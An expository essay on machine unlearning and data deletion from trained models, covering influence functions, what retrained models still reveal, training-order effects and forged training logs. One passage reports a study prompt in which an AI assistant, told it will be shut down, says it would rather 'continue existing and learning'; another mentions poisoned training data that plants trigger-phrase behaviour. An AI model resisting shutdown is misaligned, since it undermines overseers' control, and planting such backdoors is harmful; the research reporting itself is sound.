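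Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the effects of actually removing training images. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the two matched closely. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters whose training had not settled at a minimum, so the formula's derivation no longer strictly applied. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 across the 100 most influential training images. After removing an image, however, they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again from random ones. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict how a trained model adjusts to a missing record, which may differ from what a fresh training run would produce.

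### Influence in language models

The Hessian of a language model with 52 billion parameters has 52 billion rows and as many columns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, using an approximation that breaks the Hessian into manageable blocks. For each of a set of prompts and answers, they searched at least ten million passages of training text for the ones that had most increased the answer's probability.

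Influence was quite concentrated in the model with 22 billion parameters, where the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. But 1% of ten million passages is 100,000, and single passages had small effects. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 would raise the probability by roughly a tenth, and scores above that were rare. None of the eight answers they plotted had a passage scoring above 1. They concluded that the models had learned these answers from many examples and weren't reciting a handful.

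The passages that most influenced a model's answer differed with the model's size. One prompt told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down and asked for its consent, and the assistant answered that it would rather "continue existing and learning". In the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but otherwise had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition government. In the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, and a piece about living with chronic illness.

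Suppose a real patient wrote the piece on chronic illness and later asked for its deletion. The piece had influenced an answer about machines, but that answer revealed nothing about the patient. Removing the piece might make the answer very slightly less likely. Most effects of one person's writing on a large model are probably like this, and it seems unlikely that anyone would notice if they were gone.

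At least some facts are different. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar analysis on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked the models 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked five million training documents by their influence on each answer.

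For 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model, and 30% in the larger one, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents. For the reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the five million documents. The influential documents for reasoning tended to show how to do a type of calculation, so a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others. Different factual questions mostly had different influential documents, and each document had more influence.

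A request to delete personal data will often concern a fact, so these results suggest that removing the right few documents could matter. However, it is uncertain how far the results apply to personal data. The height of Everest appears on a vast number of web pages, most of which weren't among the five million documents, while a private phone number may appear on only one or two. Influence on the phone number is therefore probably much more concentrated than on anything Ruis and colleagues tested, though they didn't test this.

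Grosse and colleagues found that a training passage had significant influence only when the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to almost nothing. A web page that reads "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" would therefore score highly for a prompt that gives Susan's name, but a list that puts the number before the name might score close to zero. The list could still matter when someone types in the number and asks whose it is, so a developer who chooses a forget set by testing only one kind of prompt could easily leave the list out.

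### How far to trust the estimates

Influence functions are not reliable enough for a company to calculate a score for each person who asks for deletion and retrain only when the score is high. This is partly because they estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

Grosse and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Basu and others, and several later ones, that found influence functions to be inaccurate for modern neural networks. They also describe *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Bae and colleagues, which split the error into five sources and found that three dominated. Those three came from two assumptions in the derivation. The first is that there is a single best set of parameters, but a large network has many that do about equally well. The second is that training has reached the minimum, but developers normally stop earlier to save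 computation and avoid overfitting.

According to Bae and colleagues, the formula in such networks approximates the response to a gentler change than retraining. The change starts from the trained model and raises or lowers its loss on one record, while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training data close to what they were. The result, called the proximal Bregman response function, describes a nearby model that has shifted a little because of that record. Retraining starts from random parameters, so the retrained model may be far from this one.

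Grosse and colleagues found that their estimates correlated well with this gentler change. They didn't test whether the change resembles retraining, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training. They also left out some of each model's parameters, and they studied models before the final stages of training that turn them into chatbots.

Some evidence still supports the estimates. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model, then repeated the fine-tuning without the documents that had the highest influence scores. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the ranking contained real information about what the model had learned from. It seems reasonable to use influence scores to find documents worth a closer look, but risky to treat a low score as proof that deleting a document would change nothing.

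A document's influence also depends on which output is measured. A document containing Ana's phone number may have no measurable effect on a model's average performance, yet entirely determine how the model completes the sentence "Ana's phone number is". A company that measured only the average would conclude that Ana's data didn't matter. To avoid this mistake, it would have to guess which outputs Ana cares about. Scoring only her documents on those outputs takes fairly little computation once the Hessian approximation exists, but searching the whole training set for everything that contributed to an output takes far more. Ruis and colleagues note that a full ranking for a single question takes about as much computation as training the model did, which is why they used a sample.

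Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, a review of erasure and rectification under the GDPR, conclude that measuring the influence of a specific piece of training data on a model "remains an open problem". The French regulator also treats tracing individual contributions as a matter for research. Graßhoff and colleagues consider privacy audits the most mature way to identify what a generative model has stored. In many of these audits, the developer plants made-up secrets, known as canaries, in the training data and later checks whether the model leaks them. Only someone who controls the training can do this, and it measures the model's general tendency to leak, which may reveal little about whether the model has stored a particular person's details.

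### Two documents and one phone number

Even perfect measurements of influence would not settle whose deletion matters, because the influences of separate records don't add up. Suppose that two documents in the training data give Ana's phone number, and that the model has learned it from them. Retraining on different selections of the data gives these results:

| Ana's documents in the training data | Probability that the model gives her number |
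|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 |
| Only the first | 0.9 |
| Only the second | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

Removing either of Ana's two documents alone changes the probability by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but removing both changes it by 0.89. Adding up the two separate effects therefore gives 0, which misses the influence of her data.

A company that screened deletion requests by individual influence would find that neither document made a difference on its own, and would keep both. If Ana knew about only one of them, the company could remove it, retrain from scratch at enormous expense and meet the retraining standard exactly for that document, but the new model would output her number just as often as the old one.

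Feldman and Zhang's method would do better here, more or less by accident, because each of their networks trains on a random 70% of the data. The second document would be missing from about 30% of the runs, and in those runs the first document would make a difference of 0.89. Its average score would be 0.3 × 0.89, or about 0.27. But the score falls as copies are added. With ten documents, the other nine would all be missing in only about two runs in 100,000, and each document's score would again be practically zero.

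Individual scores can also add up to more than the data's combined effect. In the earlier example, a model could infer Carlos's whereabouts on Thursday only by combining a sentence about him with one about Susan's home. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Carlos being in Philadelphia if it has trained on both sentences, and 0.01 otherwise. Removing either sentence lowers the probability by 0.89, and so does removing both. The two individual influences sum to 1.78, which is twice the combined effect and more than any probability can change.

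The phone number example shows why a person's forget set should contain everything about the fact in question, including copies that other people posted. In the Carlos example, by contrast, removing one sentence is enough, and it need not be the one about him. A developer who considers documents one at a time can't tell these situations apart. Koh and Liang's formula deals with one small change at a time, and they described the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as the patients from one hospital, as an open question. Later researchers extended influence functions to groups of records, but the same doubts about deep networks apply to these methods.

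### Whose deletion would change the model

If a person's records resemble many others, retraining a model without them would change almost nothing. Veale and colleagues wrote in 2018 that removing one individual would often have little impact on the patterns a model has learned. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that if a model hasn't memorised the forget set (the data to be erased), the right response under the approximate version of the retraining standard is to leave the model alone, since it is already close to the retrained one. The argument is correct, but to act on it a company would have to know that the model hadn't memorised the records, and nobody has a trustworthy way to check this in a large language model without heavy computation.

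The same person can have both ordinary and unusual records, so it is also easy to misjudge who is typical. Ana's holiday photographs may look like everybody else's, but her phone number is unique. Some systems also depend heavily on data from each user. Veale and colleagues mention automated lip-reading, which works much better on people whose own speech was in the training data. Even an ordinary speaker whose videos were deleted from such a system would notice the difference at once.

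Retraining without an outlier can change a model a lot, and Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the record affects only the model's handling of that record, as with the mislabelled cat, the retrained model loses the memorised answer and otherwise behaves as before. Deletion works best for the person who asked in this case. If the record also has high cross-influence, the retrained model does worse on other cases too. Feldman and Zhang found hundreds of test images whose correct classification depended heavily on a single training image. If a hospital's model had learned about a rare disease from one patient, deleting that patient's record might make the model worse at recognising the disease in the next patient.

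With differential privacy, hiding the contribution of one extreme record, such as Bill Gates's in a table of people's wealth, can take so much noise that the results become useless. Veale and colleagues point out that outliers may be vulnerable people as well as powerful ones, and that these may be the people who most need data protection.

A group can change a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the training data. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients' records to predict who would soon be readmitted to hospital. Three of the 24 children under ten in the data had been readmitted. To test whether influence functions could trace a fault to its cause, they created a fault by removing 20 of the children who had not been readmitted. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the new model misjudged many of the children in the test data. For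 one misjudged child, each of those four had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

Although the experiment was about finding faults, it amounts to 20 families asking for deletion at once. Their requests would have removed about 0.1% of the records and changed the predictions for children in general, including those whose parents had not asked for deletion. Veale and colleagues suggest that people who dislike what a model infers about a group they belong to could coordinate their erasure requests, much as they already organise petitions online. Coordinated requests would affect a model's general patterns, which a single request seldom does, but they could just as easily make the model less accurate about group members whose data remained.

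## What a perfectly retrained model still knows

Suppose Ana asks a company to delete her data. The company removes her records from the training set and retrains its model from scratch. This meets the retraining standard exactly. Someone then asks the new model about Ana, and it answers correctly. Perhaps other people's documents mention her, or the model can infer the answer from data about people like her, or the question contained part of the answer. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the company was supposed to remove.

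### Facts that other people wrote down

For *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, in a different style each time, such as a career timeline or an interview. The other 60 appear in only one document each, 12 per document. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on all five documents and another on only four. They then asked both copies about the professors and scored from 0 to 100 how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

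| Questions about | Trained on all five documents | Retrained without one |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 professors found only in the deleted document | 83.8 | 5.2 |
| The 60 professors found in all five | 98.6 | 98.3 |

Retraining a model without a document about Ana works almost perfectly if no other document in the training data mentions her, but achieves almost nothing if four others contain the same facts. Jeung and colleagues think this is how it should work. In their example, a newspaper and Wikipedia both describe an earthquake in Tokyo. If the newspaper's article has to be removed, the model should lose the article's wording but still know about the earthquake. That seems right for an earthquake but less obviously right for Ana's home address, and retraining treats the two in the same way.

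Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it is already equivalent to a model retrained without them. But the data do include people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, taken at Disney World for instance, and CommonCanvas can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user types the name. Similarly, Ana's friends may have posted photographs of her.

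### Inferences from everyone else's data

A model can also correctly infer facts about Ana when nothing in its training data concerns her. In another example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user types in facts about that person, perhaps public ones such as their address, and the model's reply reveals their health status.

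Deleting one person's record can make little difference to what a model infers about them. Suppose a model has learned from the records of 500 retired miners in one town, 400 of whom have lung disease. It estimates an 80% chance of the disease for any retired miner from that town. If one of the sick miners asks for deletion and the developer retrains without his record, 399 of the remaining 499 have the disease, and the estimate for him is 79.96%.

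Bogen and colleagues also point out that a retrained model might still produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. This is a much weaker case. Even if the model can work out the area code from the town where Susan lives, the other seven digits of a North American number allow up to ten million combinations, and knowing the format hardly helps to choose among them. A retrained model is likely to be right mainly when a question has few possible answers and the answer tends to go with things that other people's data reveal, as lung disease does with mining.

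Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, measured how often a retrained model still reveals deleted facts, using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They compared a model trained on all the authors with one retrained without 20 of them. When asked directly about those 20, the model trained on everything revealed the facts about them in 98.25% of its answers, and the retrained model did so in 23.75%. When the questions gave only a general description instead of the author's name, the rates were 15.6% and 3.6%.

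The 23.75% probably overstates what a retrained model would reveal about a real person's private affairs. One question asks how Baku inspired an author called Elvin Mammadov. The right answer mentions the city's rich culture, its history and its bustling life, and the retrained model mentioned its rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Almost anyone could have guessed that. Another language model judged the answers and was supposed to ignore anything a reader could guess from the question, but it seems to have counted some guesses.

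The invented authors are probably also more alike than real people, because the language model GPT-4 wrote them. When Jeung and colleagues first had GPT-4 invent their professors, nearly 40% had graduated in 2010 and far too many were Canadian. They revised their instructions four times to get a more varied set, which may be one reason their retrained model scored only 5.2 on the professors missing from its data. The two experiments scored answers differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but both fit the idea that a retrained model can say more about a missing person when the people who remain are similar.

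Models can also put together scattered clues about one particular thing. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The place was Paris, but none of the roughly 5,000 statements identified it by itself. After training, the model could often answer questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The researchers call this ability unreliable, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two.

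Few people leave 5,000 consistent clues to a single secret, but someone who posts every day for years might leave many. Deleting the one post that names their home town would not remove the clues in their other posts.

The user can also supply the missing information. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has perfectly forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats and zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can discuss tigers again. The paper is about developers who want a model to be incapable of, say, helping to build weapons, and it explicitly leaves privacy aside. Bogen and colleagues see a related problem in their health example, where the user types in facts about the person.

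A user may need to supply only a name to get someone's personal information from a retrained model. Suppose Ana was the only woman in her fire brigade, and a newspaper article in the training data says that the brigade's only woman had a breakdown. The article doesn't name Ana, so a company that deletes every document that names her will keep the article. A user who tells the retrained model that Ana was that firefighter can then ask what happened to her.

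### Undoing training or removing knowledge

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals, each with its own reference model. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular training examples, the forget set, and "unlearning" for a more ambitious goal that reaches beyond those examples. Let D be the whole training set, S the forget set, D ∖ S the training set without S, and A(D) the model produced by running the training procedure A on D.

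Untraining: the result should be indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S)

Unlearning, in their sense: the result should be indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S_full)

Here S_full is every example in D that shows the same behaviour or concept as the examples in S. Untraining is the same as the retraining standard. Under the more ambitious goal, the developer has to remove everything of the same kind as the forget set, which is only a sample.

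Suppose the training data contain three documents that Ana wrote and 40 by other people that discuss her. If the forget set is her three documents, untraining means matching a model trained on the other 40 and the rest of the data. The ambitious goal of removing the concept "facts about Ana" means matching a model trained on none of the 43. The two goals are the same only if the forget set includes all 43.

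What untraining does to a model depends on the forget set's self-influence (another name for memorisation) and its cross-influence on other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues list three outcomes:

| Self-influence | Cross-influence | Result of untraining | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model stays as it was | Ana's holiday photographs, which resemble everybody else's |
| High | Low | The model fails on the deleted examples and otherwise works as before | The cat mislabelled as a chair |
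| High | High | The model fails on the deleted examples and does worse on others too | The only patient in the data with a rare disease |

Ana may well be unhappy with the outcome in the top row, because the model handles her photographs as well as it did before she asked for their deletion. Under the retraining standard, nothing has gone wrong. The ambitious goal always requires the model to do no better on the deleted examples than a model that never trained on anything like them. Meeting that goal here could require a large change to the model, while untraining requires none.

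The same is true of a model trained with differential privacy. A developer doesn't need to change such a model to remove a single record, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing a whole subject would still take a substantial change, because the model learned the subject from many records together.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma language model trained with differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports the share of correct statements in texts that several models wrote on topics in artificial intelligence. The average was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of about the same size, and 27.7% for the older GPT-2. VaultGemma was less accurate than Gemma 3 but still learned a great deal. A private fact that appears in only one record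 should be much harder for it to learn, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single record.

### Where the forget set ends

A company that retrains can meet either goal, depending on which records it puts in the forget set. Suppose its training data include Ana's blog, a friend's post that gives her address, a news report about her divorce, and the records of thousands of people in her town.

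| Forget set | What the retrained model might still reveal about Ana | What other people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Her blog | Her address and her divorce | Nothing |
| Every document about her | Whatever the records of similar people suggest | The friend's post and the news report |
| Everything that supports a guess about her | Very little | Their own records, and a model that knows about their town |

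Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws tend to define fairly concretely what a company must delete, such as the data in a user's account. That is close to the top row. But companies don't usually organise training data by person, so someone would have to search for the friend's post and the news report, and might never find the article about the unnamed firefighter. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that in practice a developer may be unable to list every example of a concept. For very general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, there may be no natural list of examples.

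The bottom row resembles a goal called deep unlearning, which *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes as making a fact impossible to infer from the knowledge that remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives an example of why this is difficult. A model appeared to have lost the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. But it still knew that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Those two facts make it likely that Bridgewater is too.

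Somebody must choose which of the two supporting facts to remove to block that inference, and the original request gives no guidance. With personal data, the supporting fact is often about someone else, like the sentence about Susan's home that shows where Carlos will be on Thursday. It is also unclear how much to remove. Bogen and colleagues note that removing everything related to Spiderman could mean removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

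In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model has forgotten a whole person. They invented 60 people, each with 24 images and written details, and trained image-and-text models on the profiles. They then used several approximate methods to make the models forget five of the people. One method cut a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on direct questions about those five from 98.6% to 44.8%. But the model's accuracy on questions that required combining clues, such as naming someone related to the person, rose slightly, from 71.1% to 75.6%.

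Sun and colleagues treat any correct answer as evidence that the model retains information about the person. This seems too strict, because the same model correctly answered 24.4% of the questions about combining clues before it had trained on any of the profiles, presumably by guessing or by using what was in the question. A model retrained on the other 55 people might do better still, because the profiles describe relationships between people. Sun and colleagues didn't train such a model, so we can't tell from their results whether a correct answer depends on what the model retained from the deleted profiles or could be worked out from the other 55.

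With an approximate method, a badly drawn forget set also causes problems that it doesn't cause with retraining. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that an incomplete forget set leaves memorised data in the model, and that adding data the model never saw does little for forgetting and badly damages the model's other abilities. Under retraining, listing a document that was never in the training set changes nothing. Ana could therefore safely list every web page she can think of if the company retrains the model, but the same list might damage the model if the company adjusts it instead.

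### Skills learned from deleted data

So far, the retraining standard has seemed too weak for the person requesting erasure, but it can also require more than a company would like. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill or habit that a model gained from certain training data and can apply far beyond that data. In their main example, a company trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The model gets better at mathematics, and the company later has to delete the solutions.

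The company could block the model from answering the questions in the deleted set. A test limited to those questions would then find nothing, although the model would be just as good at other mathematics. The company would still benefit from data it had no right to use. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on new problems of the same general kind and comparing its results with those of a retrained model.

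Suppose the original model solves 80% of new problems. If the retrained model solves 60%, then a model that still solves 80% after deletion has kept some of the influence of the unauthorised solutions, and its score should fall. If the retrained model solves 79%, because textbooks and other permitted data teach the same methods, the company may keep nearly all of the skill. A model that solves only 20% after deletion doesn't meet the standard in either case, because it has lost skills it would have learned from the remaining data.

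Yoon and colleagues make the same argument about poisoned data, which an attacker adds to a training set to make a model misbehave, for example whenever a certain phrase appears. The attacker wants the model to learn a behaviour and doesn't care whether the model can repeat the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Pawelczyk and others in which approximate methods often failed to remove such behaviour, even when the forget set consisted entirely of the poisoned examples.

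With personal data, the point matters mainly when many people's data must be deleted at once. If a hospital unlawfully trained a diagnostic model on thousands of patients' records, and the model's skill came from those records, blocking it from repeating any patient's details would leave the skill in place, while retraining without the records would remove it. Yoon and colleagues accept that the result may be a less capable model.

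### A defect or the right result?

If the aim is to keep the miner's lung disease secret, a retrained model that still points to it looks defective. Specialists in statistical privacy have argued that privacy rules shouldn't try to prevent this kind of inference. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the US census, criticises the traditional approach of comparing what people could learn about someone before and after a data release. Under that approach, even learning that smoking causes cancer counts as a breach of privacy, because an insurer who learns it from a study knows something new about every smoker, including those who took no part. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response by experts on differential privacy and cryptography to another paper on the census, takes the position stated in its title.

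The argument carries over to deletion fairly well. The miner's record changed the estimate by 0.04 percentage points, so the model would have pointed to his illness even without his data. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete the records of other miners who hadn't asked for deletion, or remove a link between mining and lung disease that doctors may need. Bogen and colleagues suggest that leftover inferences may not matter when the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, as long as the company had proper consent for the data behind those inferences, including any data in the prompt.

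But this argument doesn't excuse a model that gives out Ana's address from her friend's post. The model learned the address from a document about her rather than inferring it from general patterns, so the forget set should have included the post. The scattered clues in someone's old posts belong in the forget set for the same reason, although it may be hard to recognise them all.

People who ask for deletion may feel misled by what a retrained model can infer. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing training data can give the false impression that a model can no longer output the information. Kim and colleagues call the usual definition "not fully sufficient" and aim to keep the target facts out of a model's answers, even when a retrained model would give them. California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of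 someone. This makes sense for the miner, because an insurer's correct guess about his health could harm him as much as a copy of his medical record.

Leaving general inferences in place seems to be the right result for a rule meant to undo the use of a person's data. But no forget set will do much for someone who wants the fact itself to stay private, unless it includes other people's records. Bogen and colleagues propose treating the inference differently depending on whether it has been saved. If a company has saved the model's guess about the miner in his customer file, it has created a new record about him and may have to delete it. If the model can only make the guess when a user types in his details, there is no record to delete, and they think blocking the answer may be more appropriate.

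## Whether there is one retrained model to match, and who could check

Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues both use definitions of the retraining standard that compare distributions of models. This allows for different random seeds, but the definitions still treat the training procedure as fixed. In practice, developers settle many details of the procedure before the personal data are removed.

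Suppose a company trained models at ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the rate whose model did best on a test. All ten models used Ana's records in training. If the company retrains without her records at the same learning rate, it keeps a choice that her data may have influenced. If it repeats the search, it has to train ten models instead of one and might choose a different rate. One person's records would rarely change the choice, but thousands of patients' records in an unlawful hospital model easily could.

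Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model that learned from Ana's blog wrote some of the new model's training data, removing the blog from that data doesn't remove the text the earlier model wrote.

Developers also train large language models in stages, typically with general text first, then examples of following instructions, then examples of refusing dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up different. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that this makes matching the retrained model impossible for most of the erasure methods people use on language models.

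### When the order of training differs

Yu and colleagues study "local" methods, which adjust a model using only the forget set because reprocessing the retain set takes too much computation. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the model perform worse on the records in the forget set.

The difficulty can be seen in a model with one parameter, w, which starts at 0 and is trained in two stages with one record each. Each stage moves w halfway from its current value to the record's answer, which is 8 for Ann and 2 for Ben. Training on Ann and then Ben takes w to 4 and then 3. Training on Ben and then Ann takes it to 1 and then 4.5. If Ben then asks for deletion, a model retrained on Ann's record alone has w = 4, whichever order the company used originally.

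Suppose each step of gradient ascent increases w's distance from Ben's answer by 10%. The model at 3 reaches 3.95 after seven steps, close to the correct value of 4. The model at 4.5 starts above 4, so each step moves it further away, to 4.75 after the first and 6.87 after the seventh. A developer who has the model but doesn't know its history can't tell whether to take seven steps or none.

The theorem extends this to models with many parameters. Each training stage fits its data X, with answers y, by choosing the parameters θ that minimise:

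‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

The first term is the error on that stage's data. The second penalises moving far from θ_prev, the parameters from the previous stage, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Both then go through gradient ascent with step size η on the same forget set of k records, X_U.

Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' parameters before unlearning, and Δ_t the difference after t steps. The answers in the forget set affect both models' updates identically, so they cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. That leaves:

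Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U

Here I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. At each step, M stretches the part of the difference that lies in directions the forget set affects, and leaves the rest alone. In the example, the gap between the two models grows from 1.5 to 2.9 after seven steps and to 176 after 50. Yu and colleagues prove that, if the data come from continuous distributions, the chance that Δ₀ has no part in those directions is zero. After enough steps, the average squared difference d between the two models' predictions on test data therefore satisfies:

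d ≥ c (1 + ρ)^(2t)

Both c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data. Once d is large enough, the two models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

I think the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent ruins any model, whatever its history, if it runs for long enough. In the example, the model that did so well after seven steps is at 119 after 50. Developers therefore stop early, and the theorem guarantees failure only after a number of steps that may be more than anyone would take. Yu and colleagues recognise the problem, and their experiments test whether models diverge within the first few steps.

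They started from five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and trained each in four stages. One stage taught the model to answer unsafe questions with "Sorry, I can not assist you". The other three covered following instructions, facts about invented authors, and school mathematics. They made four versions of each model, putting the refusal stage first, second, third or fourth and keeping the other stages in the same order. Then they made every version unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO.

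The table shows how much the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rewordings of it fell after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Place of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
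| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Unlearning used half the learning rate for the two largest models, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Within each column, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the refusal stage, and in the largest Qwen model the refusals became more likely. Across all three methods, unlearning was slowest straight after the refusal stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The one-parameter example behaves similarly, since the model trained on Ben's record last is closest to his answer and so moves least at each step.

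Unlearning the refusals also changed the models' accuracy in mathematics, by an amount that depended on the order. After gradient ascent, the change differed between the best and worst orders by 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B, but only 12 for Llama 8B.

Because the other three stages always came in the same order, all four versions of a model have the same retrained model, apart from random variation. If the versions behave very differently after unlearning, at most one of them can match it. Yu and colleagues didn't train that retrained model, so we can't tell how close any version came. Most of the results come from single runs. When the team repeated the unlearning of the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, the results agreed closely at first and then spread out, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

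The training order also affected whether a model lost the information or only one wording of it. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on two wordings of the same unsafe answer, plus a refusal, in each of the six possible orders. They then made it unlearn one wording. The other wording became much less likely only in the two orders where the unlearned wording had come first. If the same is true of personal data, a method that removes "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" might leave "call Susan on 555-123-4567" intact, depending on the order in which the model learned them.

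Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: working without knowledge of the model's training history, using only the forget set, and matching the retrained model. The result doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, certified methods, or methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA. It also doesn't affect full retraining, since a company that knows the order of its own training stages can repeat them without the deleted data. The result matters most for someone who downloads a model and has no record of how its developer trained it.

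### Forged training histories

Suppose Ana doesn't trust the company, and a regulator asks it to prove that it retrained without her data. The new model's parameters alone prove little, so the company could hand over a training log. The log contains the parameters saved after each step, called checkpoints, and the batch of records used in that step. The regulator can start from any checkpoint, repeat the next step with its listed batch, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If every step matches and no batch includes Ana's records, the log seems to prove that the model never trained on them.

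Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how a dishonest company could produce such a log without retraining anything. A training step usually moves the parameters by the average of the moves computed from each record in the batch. Suppose Ana's record gives a move of 3 and the other record in her batch gives 5, so the average is 4. Two other people's records that give 2 and 6 have the same average, so the company can log them in place of Ana's batch. The checkpoints stay the same, and the step still matches. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

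Large batches make forging easier, because their averages differ less. The chance that a batch's average is more than e from the overall average is at most σ²/(b e²), where σ² is the variance of single records and b is the batch size. With σ² = 1 and e = 0.1, this chance is at most 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew many random batches of 1,000 images that didn't include the image to be deleted, and kept the batch that best imitated the original training step. The resulting parameters were within about 0.000001 of the originals.

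Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's parameters or its training log, and that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". Similarly, differential privacy is a property of a procedure and can't be verified from a single output. Thudi and colleagues also argue that approximate unlearning is ill-defined, because a company could satisfy it without changing the model at all. This is a strong objection to definitions that compare one set of parameters with another. It is weaker against definitions that compare the distributions two procedures produce over many runs, because a company that does nothing fails that comparison whenever Ana's data made a real difference. But the regulator usually has only one model and one log, and can't see the distributions.

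### Whether a forgery would pass

Later researchers tested whether forged logs would fool a careful checker. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given training step exactly. These conditions are quick to check and held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. In a talk about this work, Baluta suggested using it in lawsuits where artists claim that a company trained a model on their work.

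An exact match is a demanding test because even honest steps don't always match exactly when repeated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a chip may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the resulting errors in four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million parameters. At standard precision, these honest errors were at most about 0.000001. Forging a whole batch gave errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest ones. At one lower-precision setting, the forged errors were still about 100 times larger.

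Forging was sometimes much more accurate when only one record in a batch needed replacing. The error was smaller when the model already fitted that record well, because the record then barely affected the training step and a similar one could easily replace it. Forging is therefore hardest for unusual records, which are also the ones a person may most want removed. A forger must also replace the record every time it appears in training, including early on, when the model fits it badly.

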